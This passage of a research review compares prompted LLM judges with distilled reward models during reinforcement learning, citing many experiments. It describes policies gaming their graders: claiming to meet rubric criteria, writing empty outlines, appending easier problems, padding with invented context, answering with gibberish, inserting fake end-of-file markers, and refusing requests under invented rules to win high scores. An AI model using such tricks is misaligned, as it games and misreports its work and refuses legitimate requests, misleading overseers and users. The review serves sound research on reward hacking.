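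The stricter grading may also have been too harsh on some honest answers. Regrading lowered the score of the other recipe's policy only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889, but the keyword search had flagged just 1.7% of its responses, so the judge reread very few of them. The comparison shows that this policy seldom made such claims, and it doesn't show much about how the judge grades ordinary work under the stricter instruction.

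By step 600, the claims had also weakened the training signal. In 41.2% of groups, all eight responses received full credit. Within such a group, the rubric score does not reward a real answer more than an empty claim, even if the group contains both.

The claims may have come from the policy's training before reinforcement learning, when it learned to copy answers from a larger teacher model. The teacher's prompt contained the rubric and told it to maximize the score. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the teacher's answers mixed claims of success with real content, and that reinforcement learning then amplified the claims. In the other recipe, the policy wrote its own responses and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, so it never copied whole answers.

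Changing the teacher's prompt didn't solve the problem. In a second run, the prompt asked the teacher for a complete answer and didn't tell it to maximize its score, but the policy learned to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it listed instructions to discuss performance and provide a numerical example, but did neither. The judge gave it all 30 points. By step 896, 42.6% of responses had at least five bullet points starting with words like "Discuss", and regrading lowered the average score from 0.68 to 0.36. Legitimate advice can also fit this pattern, so 42.6% isn't the exact share of hacked answers.

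In both runs, the judge gave credit to responses that only mentioned the required content. Boilerplate can earn credit in a similar way. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a stock disclaimer can satisfy a criterion that asks only whether the response advises seeing a doctor. When training Kimi K2, Moonshot added a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

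### An easier problem in place of the one set

A judge also has to work out which problem the policy's text is solving, and a policy can exploit this by adding a problem of its own. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found this in *ScalePRM* when they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics. They scored its solutions with a 14-billion-parameter judge, which they had fine-tuned on about 63,000 verification examples to give a yes-or-no verdict without a reference answer.

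The policy attempted the problem it was given, then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve, along with the solution. The judge evaluated the added problem and awarded full marks. With two versions of the judge, one that marked each step of the solution and one that also explained its marks, the training reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps. Training against a third version, which gave only a final verdict, looked smooth until it suddenly collapsed around training step 400. Accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

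This pattern emerged in training and depended on the judge's task as well as its skill. The added solution was correct, so a judge looking for mistakes had little to object to, whereas a judge with the right answer to the original problem would have had something to compare it with. Rahman and colleagues closed the loophole with a format rule that allowed one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. Any other response earned zero. The judge that explained its marks had been useless without this rule, but with it trained a policy to 47.4% average accuracy on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on checks against the true answers.

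These results come from a trained judge, so they don't show how quickly a prompted one would fail. But the weakness has little to do with fine-tuning, because any model that grades free text without a reference has to identify which part is the answer, and a policy can make that harder.

Rahman and colleagues also found tricks that exploited the way they turned step-by-step marks into a reward. One formula was

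reward = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

Here k is the number of steps the judge marked as correct, n is the total number of steps, and y is 1 if the final verdict is yes and 0 otherwise. A policy can raise k/n without fixing any errors by splitting easy steps into smaller ones. For one problem, the solution had 19 steps early in training and 39 later. If the judge marked two steps as wrong in each version, the share of steps marked correct would rise from 89% to 95%, adding about 0.02 to the reward. GRPO can magnify this small gain when the other scores in a group are nearly equal.

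When a different formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy did the opposite and put its whole solution into a single step to collect the full reward. Both tricks exploited the developers' formulas more than the judge's assessments. But the judge contributed to step-splitting under another formula, because it had trouble finding errors in very long solutions.

### Formatting and invented context

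Formatting alone can change how a judge scores an answer. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) reports a case that emerged by accident during a comparison of 16 training runs. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy answered questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. GPT-4o compared each response with a reference answer, using a long prompt with many worked examples.

Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct jumped from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions the policy had never trained on, and from about 30% to about 95% on HotpotQA. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs.

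Su checked whether the responses contained the reference answer or its main words. At the end of training, on a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the responses, well below the earlier peak, but only 6.7% of all responses contained the reference, compared with 8.0% for the untrained policy. About 85% of the accepted responses lacked it. The post's opening summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the accepted responses, but its table shows that it is a share of all of them.

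Random error in the judge can't explain the gap. Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times, and it gave at least 95% of them the same verdict every time. The responses looked different from those of the other runs. On HotpotQA, 59% had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a section of invented "key context", compared with at most 13%. They also used more bullet points and bold text, and were much longer.

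To isolate the effect of formatting, Su had GPT-4o rewrite responses with headings and bullet points without changing the answers, and then judged them again. Su repeated the test using a newer OpenAI model to rewrite the responses. The table shows the percentage judged correct.

| Policy | Questions | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
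| Untrained | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Exploiting the judge | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Exploiting the judge | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

The untrained policy gained between 7 and 15 percentage points from a change of style. The exploiting policy lost a little in three of the four tests, which fits Su's view that it had already learned a style that suited the judge. In the fourth it gained 10 points, so its style wasn't the best one. The test also depends on the rewriting model leaving the facts unchanged, and a model that can produce the right answer might correct a wrong one as it rewrites.

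Formatting alone probably doesn't explain the 95% peak, since rewriting never brought the untrained policy's SimpleQA score above 20%. The invented context may explain much of the rest. It gave the judge apparent support for a wrong answer, and a longer response gave the judge more text to compare with a short reference.

Su later replaced the judge's prompt with five lines that asked only whether the predicted answer meant the same as the reference. The new judge also used no random sampling. Su has trained many more policies since and hasn't seen the behavior again. The shorter prompt may be the reason, but chance could also explain it, because only one of the original 16 runs went wrong. If the risk were still one in 16, another 16 runs would all avoid it about 36% of the time.

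## What do policies exploit in a distilled reward model?

A distilled reward model gives higher scores to features that correlated with winning in its training comparisons, such as length, a confident tone or certain phrases. These features often accompany quality in the training data, but a policy can learn to produce them without it. The reward model has no written instruction for the policy to echo and no written verdict to sway.

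### Length, stray symbols and stock phrases

Length is the easiest of these features to add. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, summaries averaged 132 characters before reinforcement learning and 164 after training against the distilled reward model. People preferred the new summaries to the old ones 71% of the time, but only 59% after a statistical adjustment for length, so more than half of the margin above 50% was associated with length. Some of the extra text may have been useful detail, so the increase may not all be reward hacking. Gao and colleagues explain that hacking could follow if longer answers are better throughout the training data, because the reward model may then score longer answers higher even at lengths where more text no longer helps. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

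Lee and colleagues' summaries also often ended with extra periods or spaces, which they thought might be reward hacking. They removed these symbols before showing the summaries to people, so the human ratings don't reflect this flaw. Several summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" even though the original post didn't ask that.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a clearer case of stock phrases. A language model chose the less harmful of two answers to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, following a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness. Policies trained too long against this reward model became overly harsh, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to such prompts. When a user asked whether white people are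 superior to other races, one policy rejected the idea, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are". The reassurance might suit someone in distress, but the policy had learned to give it regardless of the question.

The confidence of the labels also mattered. When the labeling model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and policies learned to give more extreme answers. Anthropic got better behavior by restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The Bradley–Terry loss may explain this. For a label of 99%, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6 points. For a label of 60%, the gap is only 0.4, so a feature that consistently appears in the preferred answer adds much less to the score.

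The problem also occurred with human labels, so AI labels weren't its root cause. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an earlier Anthropic paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used human labels, and many of their policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They traced this partly to how they collected the data. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the reward model learned what to penalize but little about what a thoughtful answer to a sensitive question looks like, and it probably gave flat refusals very good scores.

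### The staleness argument

By the end of training, Bai and colleagues' policy had harmlessness scores near the top of the range in the reward model's training data, where examples were scarce. Lee and colleagues argue more generally that a reward model becomes stale during training. Its scores become less reliable as the policy's writing moves further from the labeled answers the reward model was trained on, whereas a prompted judge isn't trained on those answers.

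Lee and colleagues argued this without measuring reward hacking under either scorer. In their matched comparison, people preferred the prompted route's summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues suggested that the prompted route did better both because it avoided staleness and because it skipped the imperfect copying of the judge's preferences, but their experiment can't separate these causes. The judge's task also differed between the routes, since it graded single summaries in the prompted route and compared pairs in the distilled one. The researchers also chose each final checkpoint partly by inspecting its outputs, which would tend to exclude checkpoints that had gone badly wrong.

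Bai and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models, and another on the same number of comparisons, split evenly among answers from early models, answers selected for high scores, and answers from later policies. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model had learned from the mixture. But good answers are harder to tell apart, even for a reward model trained on similar ones. A reward model trained on all their data agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between early models' answers but only 67% of comparisons between later policies' answers.

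Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more labels of the same kind may not help. A reward model of limited capacity can't match its source of labels everywhere, so fitting makes it most accurate on answers that the initial policy writes often. Even with unlimited labels, the best fit for those answers generally isn't the best fit for a later policy's answers. Their correction reuses the old comparisons and gives more weight to those whose answers have become likelier:

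weight = π(preferred) · π(rejected) / ( π₀(preferred) · π₀(rejected) )

In one test, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, labeled the training pairs and compared the final summaries with reference summaries. The policy won 57.0% of these comparisons when trained with an ordinary reward model and 70.4% when Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model twice during the run. Because GPT-4.1 nano was both labeler and judge, its mistakes count as correct. The improvement therefore measures how well the policy satisfied GPT-4.1 nano's preferences, whether or not those preferences were good.

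Correcting for staleness explains only part of that improvement. At each retraining, Ackermann and colleagues also reset the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy, which let the policy move further from its starting point. In a separate comparison that used a larger reward model as the gold standard, resetting the penalty alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Each figure comes from a single run. The reweighting was also very mild. Large weights make the fit unstable, so the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. Their results support the staleness argument but don't show how much of the damage in an ordinary run comes from staleness.

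### Errors from the judge and errors from copying

A distilled reward model can be wrong because its judge was wrong, or because it copied the judge badly:

reward model − truth = (reward model − judge) + (judge − truth)

With a prompted judge, only the judge's own error remains. A simple example shows what the copying error can cost. Suppose true quality varies between answers with a variance of 1, the judge's error has a variance of 0.5, and the copying error has a variance of 0.5 as well. Suppose also that all three follow bell curves and are independent of one another. When a policy selects for high scores, Gao and colleagues' formula for independent noise gives the share of the apparent gain that is real:

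real share = variance of true quality / variance of the score

judge: 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

reward model: 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50

If the average score rises by 3 points, true quality rises by 2 points under the judge and by 1.5 under the reward model. The noisier scorer also produces a larger apparent gain from the same amount of optimization. The next table assumes that a policy finds answers scoring two standard deviations above average, about as high as the best of 25 to 30 random answers.

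| | Prompted judge | Distilled reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent gain | 2.45 | 2.83 |
| Real gain | 1.63 | 1.41 |

A developer who looked only at the scores would think that the reward model had produced the better policy.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same assumptions to relate a reward model's static accuracy to the quality lost in optimization. In the example, the judge would rank about 80% of random pairs correctly and the reward model 75%. These invented error sizes are at least plausible, since Lee and colleagues' large judge and its reward model agreed with people at similar rates. But in their work, higher static accuracy did not always lead to a better policy. They trained another reward model on labels from the same judge, given a simpler prompt. It agreed with people more often than the first reward model did, on 77.9% of pairs, but led to a worse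 policy.

### How a high score can come to mean low quality

Independent, bell-curve errors shrink the real gain but can't reverse it, while larger errors on answers unlike the training data can reverse it. To extend the earlier example, suppose 90% of the answers a policy might write resemble the training data, with an average true quality of 0 and the same errors as before. The other 10% are unfamiliar, with an average true quality of −1 and a copying-error variance of 7.5 instead of 0.5.

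| Reward model's score | Share of answers with this score that are unfamiliar | Their average true quality, familiar and unfamiliar together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 17% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 79% | 0.3 |
| 6 | 97% | −0.1 |

Selecting for higher scores mostly yields better answers up to a score of about 3. Beyond that, it mostly yields unfamiliar answers that the reward model overrates, because only large errors produce such high scores. An answer that scores 6 is on average no better than one picked at random.

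If the judge's error had a variance of 0.5 for both groups, selecting on the judge's score would keep raising quality. The staleness argument assumes that unfamiliar answers cause much larger errors in the reward model than in the judge, which isn't always true. The general models that accepted "Solution" or a blank space as an answer also made large errors on unusual text, even though nobody had fitted them to an initial policy.

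### Why a copy can be harder to exploit

Copying a judge can remove some error as well as add it, which the example leaves out. A judge may overrate one summary because of a chance choice of words and underrate a similar one. A reward model trained on thousands of such verdicts can't reproduce every quirk, so it tends to learn what the verdicts have in common.

Suppose the judge's error variance is 0.5, with 0.4 from quirks of this kind and 0.1 from a consistent bias. If the reward model averages out the quirks, keeps the bias and adds an independent error of 0.2, its total error variance is 0.3. Then 1/1.3, or 77%, of an apparent gain in its score is real, compared with 67% for the judge. The ranking of the scorers reverses because the copying error now partly cancels the judge's error instead of being independent of it.

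*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supports the idea that reward models can tolerate noisy labels. In one set of experiments, random noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Peak gold reward still grew with the number of labels in roughly the same pattern, though the fit was slightly looser. Lee and colleagues' results offer a weaker hint, because labels from their simpler prompt agreed with people on 76.1% of pairs and the reward model trained on those labels agreed more often. However, the two agreement rates were measured on different test sets.

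Averaging over many labels cancels a judge's errors only when they point in different directions. If a judge always prefers the longer answer, more labels teach the reward model the same preference more precisely. Averaging also requires enough data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Some of a judge's errors can't pass to the reward model. Lee and colleagues' judges often favored an answer because of its position in the pair, which a reward model that scores one answer at a time can't do. Other errors may not pass because the training examples never trigger them. Zhao and colleagues tested a judge fine-tuned on Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts, and it accepted far fewer near-empty answers than Qwen2.5-72B did. But the same gap in the examples can also hurt, because the reward model may give an unfamiliar answer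 a high score if no label has trained it not to.

Instructions in the text of an answer should also affect a distilled reward model less than a prompted judge. Claims to meet every criterion can sway a prompted judge, but a distilled reward model normally has no criteria in its input and is trained only to predict which answer would win. Such a claim can still raise the score if boastful or confident answers tended to win in the training data. This argument is based on how the two scorers work, not on an experiment that attacked both. A distilled reward model is also slower to repair because it has no instruction to edit. Anthropic reduced the harsh answers in *Constitutional AI* by rewriting its principles, but a new principle affects a reward model only after relabeling and retraining.

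### Eight reward models and 13 kinds of flaw

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tested how easily well-written but flawed answers can mislead reward models. Their benchmark, RewardHackBench, contains 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure. In one pair, a tenant asks about withholding rent because of mold and poor heating, and the flawed answer cites fabricated or unsupported legal authority. The other 419 pairs came from an existing test of whether scorers detect answers that don't follow instructions.

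Eight reward models that output a single number scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of the 967 pairs set aside for testing. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows the percentages overall and for five of the 13 kinds of flaw.

| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | All pairs | Invented sources | Missing part of a legal test | Reversed burden of proof | Caveats removed | Answer to a similar question |
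|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6 | 68 | 34 | 59 | 89 | 71 | 58 |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 | 70 | 94 | 46 | 87 | 74 | 58 |
| GRM (Llama 3.2) | 3 | 74 | 44 | 67 | 100 | 21 | 86 |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3 | 83 | 85 | 79 | 100 | 76 | 79 |
| RM-Mistral | 7 | 71 | 90 | 59 | 100 | 57 | 45 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8 | 84 | 85 | 69 | 100 | 63 | 90 |
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 8 | 72 | 84 | 57 | 100 | 40 | 51 |
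| InternLM2 | 20 | 80 | 98 | 61 | 100 | 77 | 65 |

These averages combine very different results for different flaws. GRM caught every reversed burden of proof, but it preferred the flawed answer in 79% of pairs where that answer had only dropped words such as "likely" and "generally". A policy trained against GRM could therefore gain reward by sounding certain, while one trained against the smallest Skywork model could gain it by inventing citations. Each legal flaw has only about 70 test pairs, so differences of a few points mean little, but these failures are too large to be chance.

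Larger reward models didn't always score higher. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model beat the 1.8-billion-parameter version by 10 points, but a 3-billion-parameter Skywork model beat both. These models also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Bai and colleagues varied size more systematically within one family, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust when policies were trained against them.

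RewardHackBench involves no policy training. It shows which flaws could earn reward, but a policy might never write some of them and might find others that the benchmark omits. Matching the lengths of the legal answers also removes length, the feature that policies can most easily exploit. Because the benchmark compares the reward models' judgments with correct answers, not with the judgments of whoever labeled their training data, it can't separate errors in the labels from errors the reward models made in learning to copy them.

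Liu and colleagues measured how a reward model's internal representation shifted between a good answer and a flawed one that it scored too highly, then compared this with the shift between short and long good answers. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.40, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation with the actual difference in length was only 0.20. The reward models seem to overrate a broader style of elaborate, confident writing, which a policy could adopt even under a strict length limit.

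## Which gives way first when both are used in the same experiment?

No one appears to have published a direct test, in which a judge and a reward model distilled from it each train a copy of the same policy and an independent gold reward scores both. Lee and colleagues came closest, but they compared only finished summaries. People preferred the summaries to the initial policy's 74% of the time when the policy was trained with the prompted judge, and 68% of the time when it was trained with the distilled reward model, so both methods had improved the policy by the checkpoints the researchers chose.

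Four other experiments compared different types of scorer in similar training runs: judges that reason against judges that give only a verdict, fine-tuned judges against untrained ones, and in one case a judge against a reward model that outputs a single number. A judge fine-tuned to give only a verdict is the closest substitute for a distilled reward model, because it also learns from stored labels and writes no reasons. In all four experiments, something else changed along with the type of scorer.

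### Bare verdicts and written reasoning in mathematics

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied verifiers, which score a policy's final answer by comparing it with a known correct one. Generative verifiers write out their reasoning before the verdict, while discriminative verifiers give the verdict directly. The generative verifiers included models with and without fine-tuning for checking answers. The discriminative verifiers were two sizes of xVerify, a fine-tuned verifier.

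The researchers first tested the verifiers with 13 kinds of fake answers to 471 problems, including a lone symbol such as "{", a string of 1,000 random characters, and a claim to know that the answer is correct. The table shows the percentage that each verifier accepted.

| Verifier | Writes reasoning | Lone symbol | Random characters | Claim to be correct | Average of all 13 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
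| **Prompted** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | 23.6 | 20.8 | 21.7 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Yes | 3.4 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| **Trained** | | | | | |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Yes | 29.5 | 10.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 |
| General-Verifier | Yes | 5.9 | 18.1 | 22.1 | 7.7 |
| xVerify-0.5B | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| xVerify-3B | No | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

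R1-Distill-Verifier is a fine-tuned version of the DeepSeek model in the first row. Huang and colleagues had that model judge answers repeatedly, kept about 20,000 judgments that matched GPT-4o's, and trained it on those. On hard cases that simple rules had rejected, the fine-tuned model recognized 62% of right answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. The same training also made it accept more fake answers.

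One transcript shows how a verifier's written reasoning can go wrong. The correct answer was 0.3, and the policy had written only "{". R1-Distill-Verifier took the number from the reference answer, reasoned that the policy's answer was the set {0.3}, treated that as equivalent to 0.3, and judged the policy right. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for xVerify's results. One is that it gives its verdict directly, without writing such intermediate steps. The other is that training on right-or-wrong verdicts teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

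Omitting the reasoning doesn't by itself stop a judge from accepting fake answers. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B answered only yes or no and accepted about two thirds of near-empty answers, while the same model accepted 1.2% of the fake answers here. The two teams used different prompts and mostly different strings, so an acceptance rate describes a model and its prompt together. Size doesn't explain xVerify's results either, since its 0.5-billion-parameter version was the smallest verifier tested and accepted the fewest fakes.

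Huang and colleagues then used several verifiers to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO. A program checked each answer first, and the verifier judged only the answers that the program rejected. The program accepted almost no wrong answers but rejected correct ones in unusual forms, such as 45° in place of π/4. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o supplied the gold reward by grading answers to 1,000 training problems.

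With R1-Distill-Verifier, the proxy reward rose sharply at about step 450 and diverged from the gold reward, which later fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. In other runs, the policy began exploiting the same verifier at about step 400 on a second set of mathematics problems and at about step 200 on general science questions. On a separate science test, the policy trained on the general science questions scored 35.9%, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

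With xVerify-3B, the proxy and gold rewards stayed within 0.004 of each other at every reported checkpoint up to step 550. Accuracy on AIME competition problems rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7%. The best checkpoints reached 17.8% with R1-Distill-Verifier and 15.3% with the program alone.

This is the clearest evidence that a fine-tuned scorer without written reasoning can outlast one that reasons, but it comes from one run with each verifier. xVerify-3B was also twice as large as R1-Distill-Verifier and had different training data, and its run ended only about 100 steps after the step at which R1-Distill-Verifier had failed. Reasoning didn't always lead to failure. General-Verifier also reasons, and policies trained with it beat those trained with the program alone on the second mathematics set (60.6% against 58.7%) and in science (45.0% against 41.4%). Huang and colleagues describe reward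 hacking in those experiments only with R1-Distill-Verifier.

### Why the untrained verifier survived

The untrained DeepSeek model, the only prompted judge in these training runs, showed no sign of exploitation. It also produced the best average score on six mathematics tests, 57.3%, compared with 55.6% for its fine-tuned version. Yet it had accepted more than a fifth of the lone symbols and random strings in the probes. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit it, but that is hard to reconcile with the same policy exploiting the fine-tuned version.

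The prompts may explain more. In the static tests, the untrained model's prompt left out the question and told it to reject nonsense such as a random string. The fine-tuned model's prompt included the question and gave no such warning. If the researchers kept these prompts for training, the untrained model was explicitly told to reject the gibberish that fooled its fine-tuned version. Leaving out the question may also have helped. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, doing so stopped Qwen2.5-72B from accepting near-empty answers to grade-school problems.

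The setup also made every verifier harder to exploit. Each one received only the extracted answer, so a policy couldn't sway it with a persuasive solution, and the rule-based filter rewarded most correct answers regardless of the verifier's verdict. Policies exploited the untrained judges of Ackermann and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, which lacked these protections, even though both judges were given the correct answer. The fact that one untrained verifier wasn't exploited behind a rule-based filter is therefore weak evidence that prompted judges are safer.

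### A scalar reward model and a pairwise judge for creative writing

Creative writing has no correct answer for a program to check. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained policies on Chinese writing tasks at Alibaba. The scorer that wrote out its reasoning was less easily exploited.

The researchers' scalar reward model outputs one number per text and was trained on about 200,000 preference pairs. Their pairwise judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reads two texts, writes criteria for the task, critiques both texts and scores each from 0 to 10. It was trained first on about 1,000 examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then with reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 preference pairs. The researchers selected those pairs with the help of a scalar reward model, so the two scorers' training data weren't independent.

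On a fixed test set of creative writing, the scalar model picked the preferred text 64.7% of the time and the judge 57.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. On everyday writing, such as messages to friends, the figures were 62.8% and 54.8%. The judge's training had also stopped early. The researchers discarded pairs on which its sampled verdicts were all correct or all wrong, and by the end this removed more than 95% of the data.

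The weaker judge nevertheless produced the better policy. Both runs started from the same 32-billion-parameter base model. Some of the scalar-trained policy's texts soon degenerated into gibberish. As a gold reward, Jia and colleagues used another scalar model, fitted to preferences on their test prompts, whose scores closely tracked human ratings. The judge-trained policy scored 3.84 on this measure, the scalar-trained policy 2.83 and the base model 1.23. Because the gold model was scalar, the judge's advantage can't come from sharing a format with it.

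The scalar-trained policy also padded its texts with explanations of why they met the request. These made up 22% of its average output, compared with 4% for the judge-trained policy. Although it sometimes wrote gibberish, the scalar-trained policy scored higher on WritingBench, a public benchmark (8.87 against 8.29), so a developer relying on that benchmark would have chosen it.

The two runs also used different training algorithms, and that difference alone could have slowed exploitation. The scalar run used GRPO, while the judge run used Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization, a new method that picks one answer in each group at random as a reference. Answers that beat the reference get an advantage of +1, and the others get −1. The method drops a group from training if its advantages are too lopsided (the absolute value of their average exceeds 0.6).

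The roommate summaries from the earlier example show how this affects a trick. They scored 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9, and the summary that scored 9 had gained four of its points by boasting. Suppose the pairwise verdicts follow those scores.

| Summary | GRPO | New method, reference scores 5 | New method, reference scores 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boasting summary (9) | +2 | +1 | Group discarded |
| Best honest summary (7) | +1 | +1 | Group discarded |

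Under GRPO, the boast earns twice the advantage of the best honest summary. Under the new method, the two earn the same advantage, and when only the boast beats the reference, the method drops the group from training. This protects against a trick while it is rare, whichever scorer is used. The protection weakens once the trick is common, because about half the group can then beat a reference that lacks it. *Writing-Zero* includes no run of the scalar model with the new method, so the judge's contribution remains unknown.

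The starting policy mattered too. The scalar model's dramatic failure occurred in the run that started from the base model. When the researchers instead started from a model already fine-tuned on writing, training against the scalar model raised the gold reward from 3.31 to 3.69, and training against the judge raised it to 3.93. Human raters compared the two resulting policies on 166 prompts. They preferred the judge-trained policy on 28, preferred the scalar-trained one on 18 and saw no difference on 120. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 46 decided cases would happen almost one time in five.

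### Judges fine-tuned on a stronger judge's labels

Liu and colleagues held more of the setup constant. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned Qwen3 judges on the results. They then used GRPO to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, with the same prompts for every judge. Their non-reasoning judges were close to distilled reward models, because each learned to predict the stronger judge's stored scores directly, and the reward was a probability-weighted average score. Unlike ordinary reward models, these judges also read written instructions, including one to give very low marks to text crafted to win a high score.

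Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. The judges ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and policies trained against the larger ones generally reached a higher peak and began reward hacking later.

The gold score kept rising for policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Static accuracy wouldn't have predicted this. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. A second 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which learned from gpt-oss-120b's scores but not its written reasoning, scored 85.1. Policies trained against it lost gold reward, as did those trained against the non-reasoning judges.

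The researchers also gave the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge a checklist that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt. Its agreement rose to 89.7, higher than that of any reasoning judge, but the policies trained against it still hacked it. Among the reasoning judges, one that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning per answer was hacked more severely than one that averaged 200, and neither held up as well as the judge that averaged 982. A reasoning judge of only 1.7 billion parameters was hacked too, though its policies lost less gold reward than those of the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

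One of these policies learned to refuse requests under invented rules, so the rising gold scores didn't mean the answers were good. That policy's gold score rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then quickly. If the faster rise began when the policy discovered these refusals, it exploited its reasoning judge too, but later and in a way that the gold judge also scored highly.

One user asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The policy refused, wrote a marker suggesting that its response had ended, and added a note that the refusal was correct. It then wrote a list of supposed rules against essays, personal development plans and texts of a set length. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated these rules as real, concluded that "there's no adversarial content" and gave the response a 9. The researchers found the same strategy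 throughout the more than 100 outputs they inspected.

A policy trained against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers learned a related trick. It wrote fake end-of-file markers and added requirements the user had never stated, which its own answer then met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and mark down the competing answer. On a benchmark of difficult prompts with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 86.2%, close to the 86.8% scored by OpenAI's o3.

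The study included one prompted judge, an untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasoned before scoring. Policies quickly earned higher scores from it, but their gold scores improved only a little. The judge's scores therefore stopped tracking the gold score early, although Liu and colleagues don't describe a collapse like the one under the non-reasoning judges. Training against this judge would have gained a developer little in gold score at any point, whereas training against a fine-tuned non-reasoning judge raised the gold score meaningfully before it fell, so a developer who stopped in time would have benefited.

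The study includes no policy trained directly on gpt-oss-120b's scores. Comparing one with policies trained against the non-reasoning judges that copied those scores would come close to the direct test, though it would require a different gold judge. The refusals suggest that gpt-oss-120b would also have been exploited, since policies that never trained on its scores found a way to fool it.

### Trained and untrained judges of the same size

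*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares trained and untrained judges more fully, on short stories. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes. This gold judge, which gives verdicts without reasoning, agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labeled about 22,000 further pairs for training smaller judges. One group of these learned to copy the labels without reasoning, while the other learned to reason first, through reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct final verdict.

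The policies trained by online DPO, a method that learns from comparisons. The policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks the better one in both orders, and the update makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. The researchers rated the policies' checkpoints in Elo points, the scale used in chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In this experiment, the gold judge decided who won.

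With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy optimized against the trained bare-verdict judge peaked at 961, and the one optimized against the untrained judge peaked at 476. By the formula, the gold judge would prefer the first policy's stories about 94% of the time. The first policy also scored higher at every matched checkpoint.

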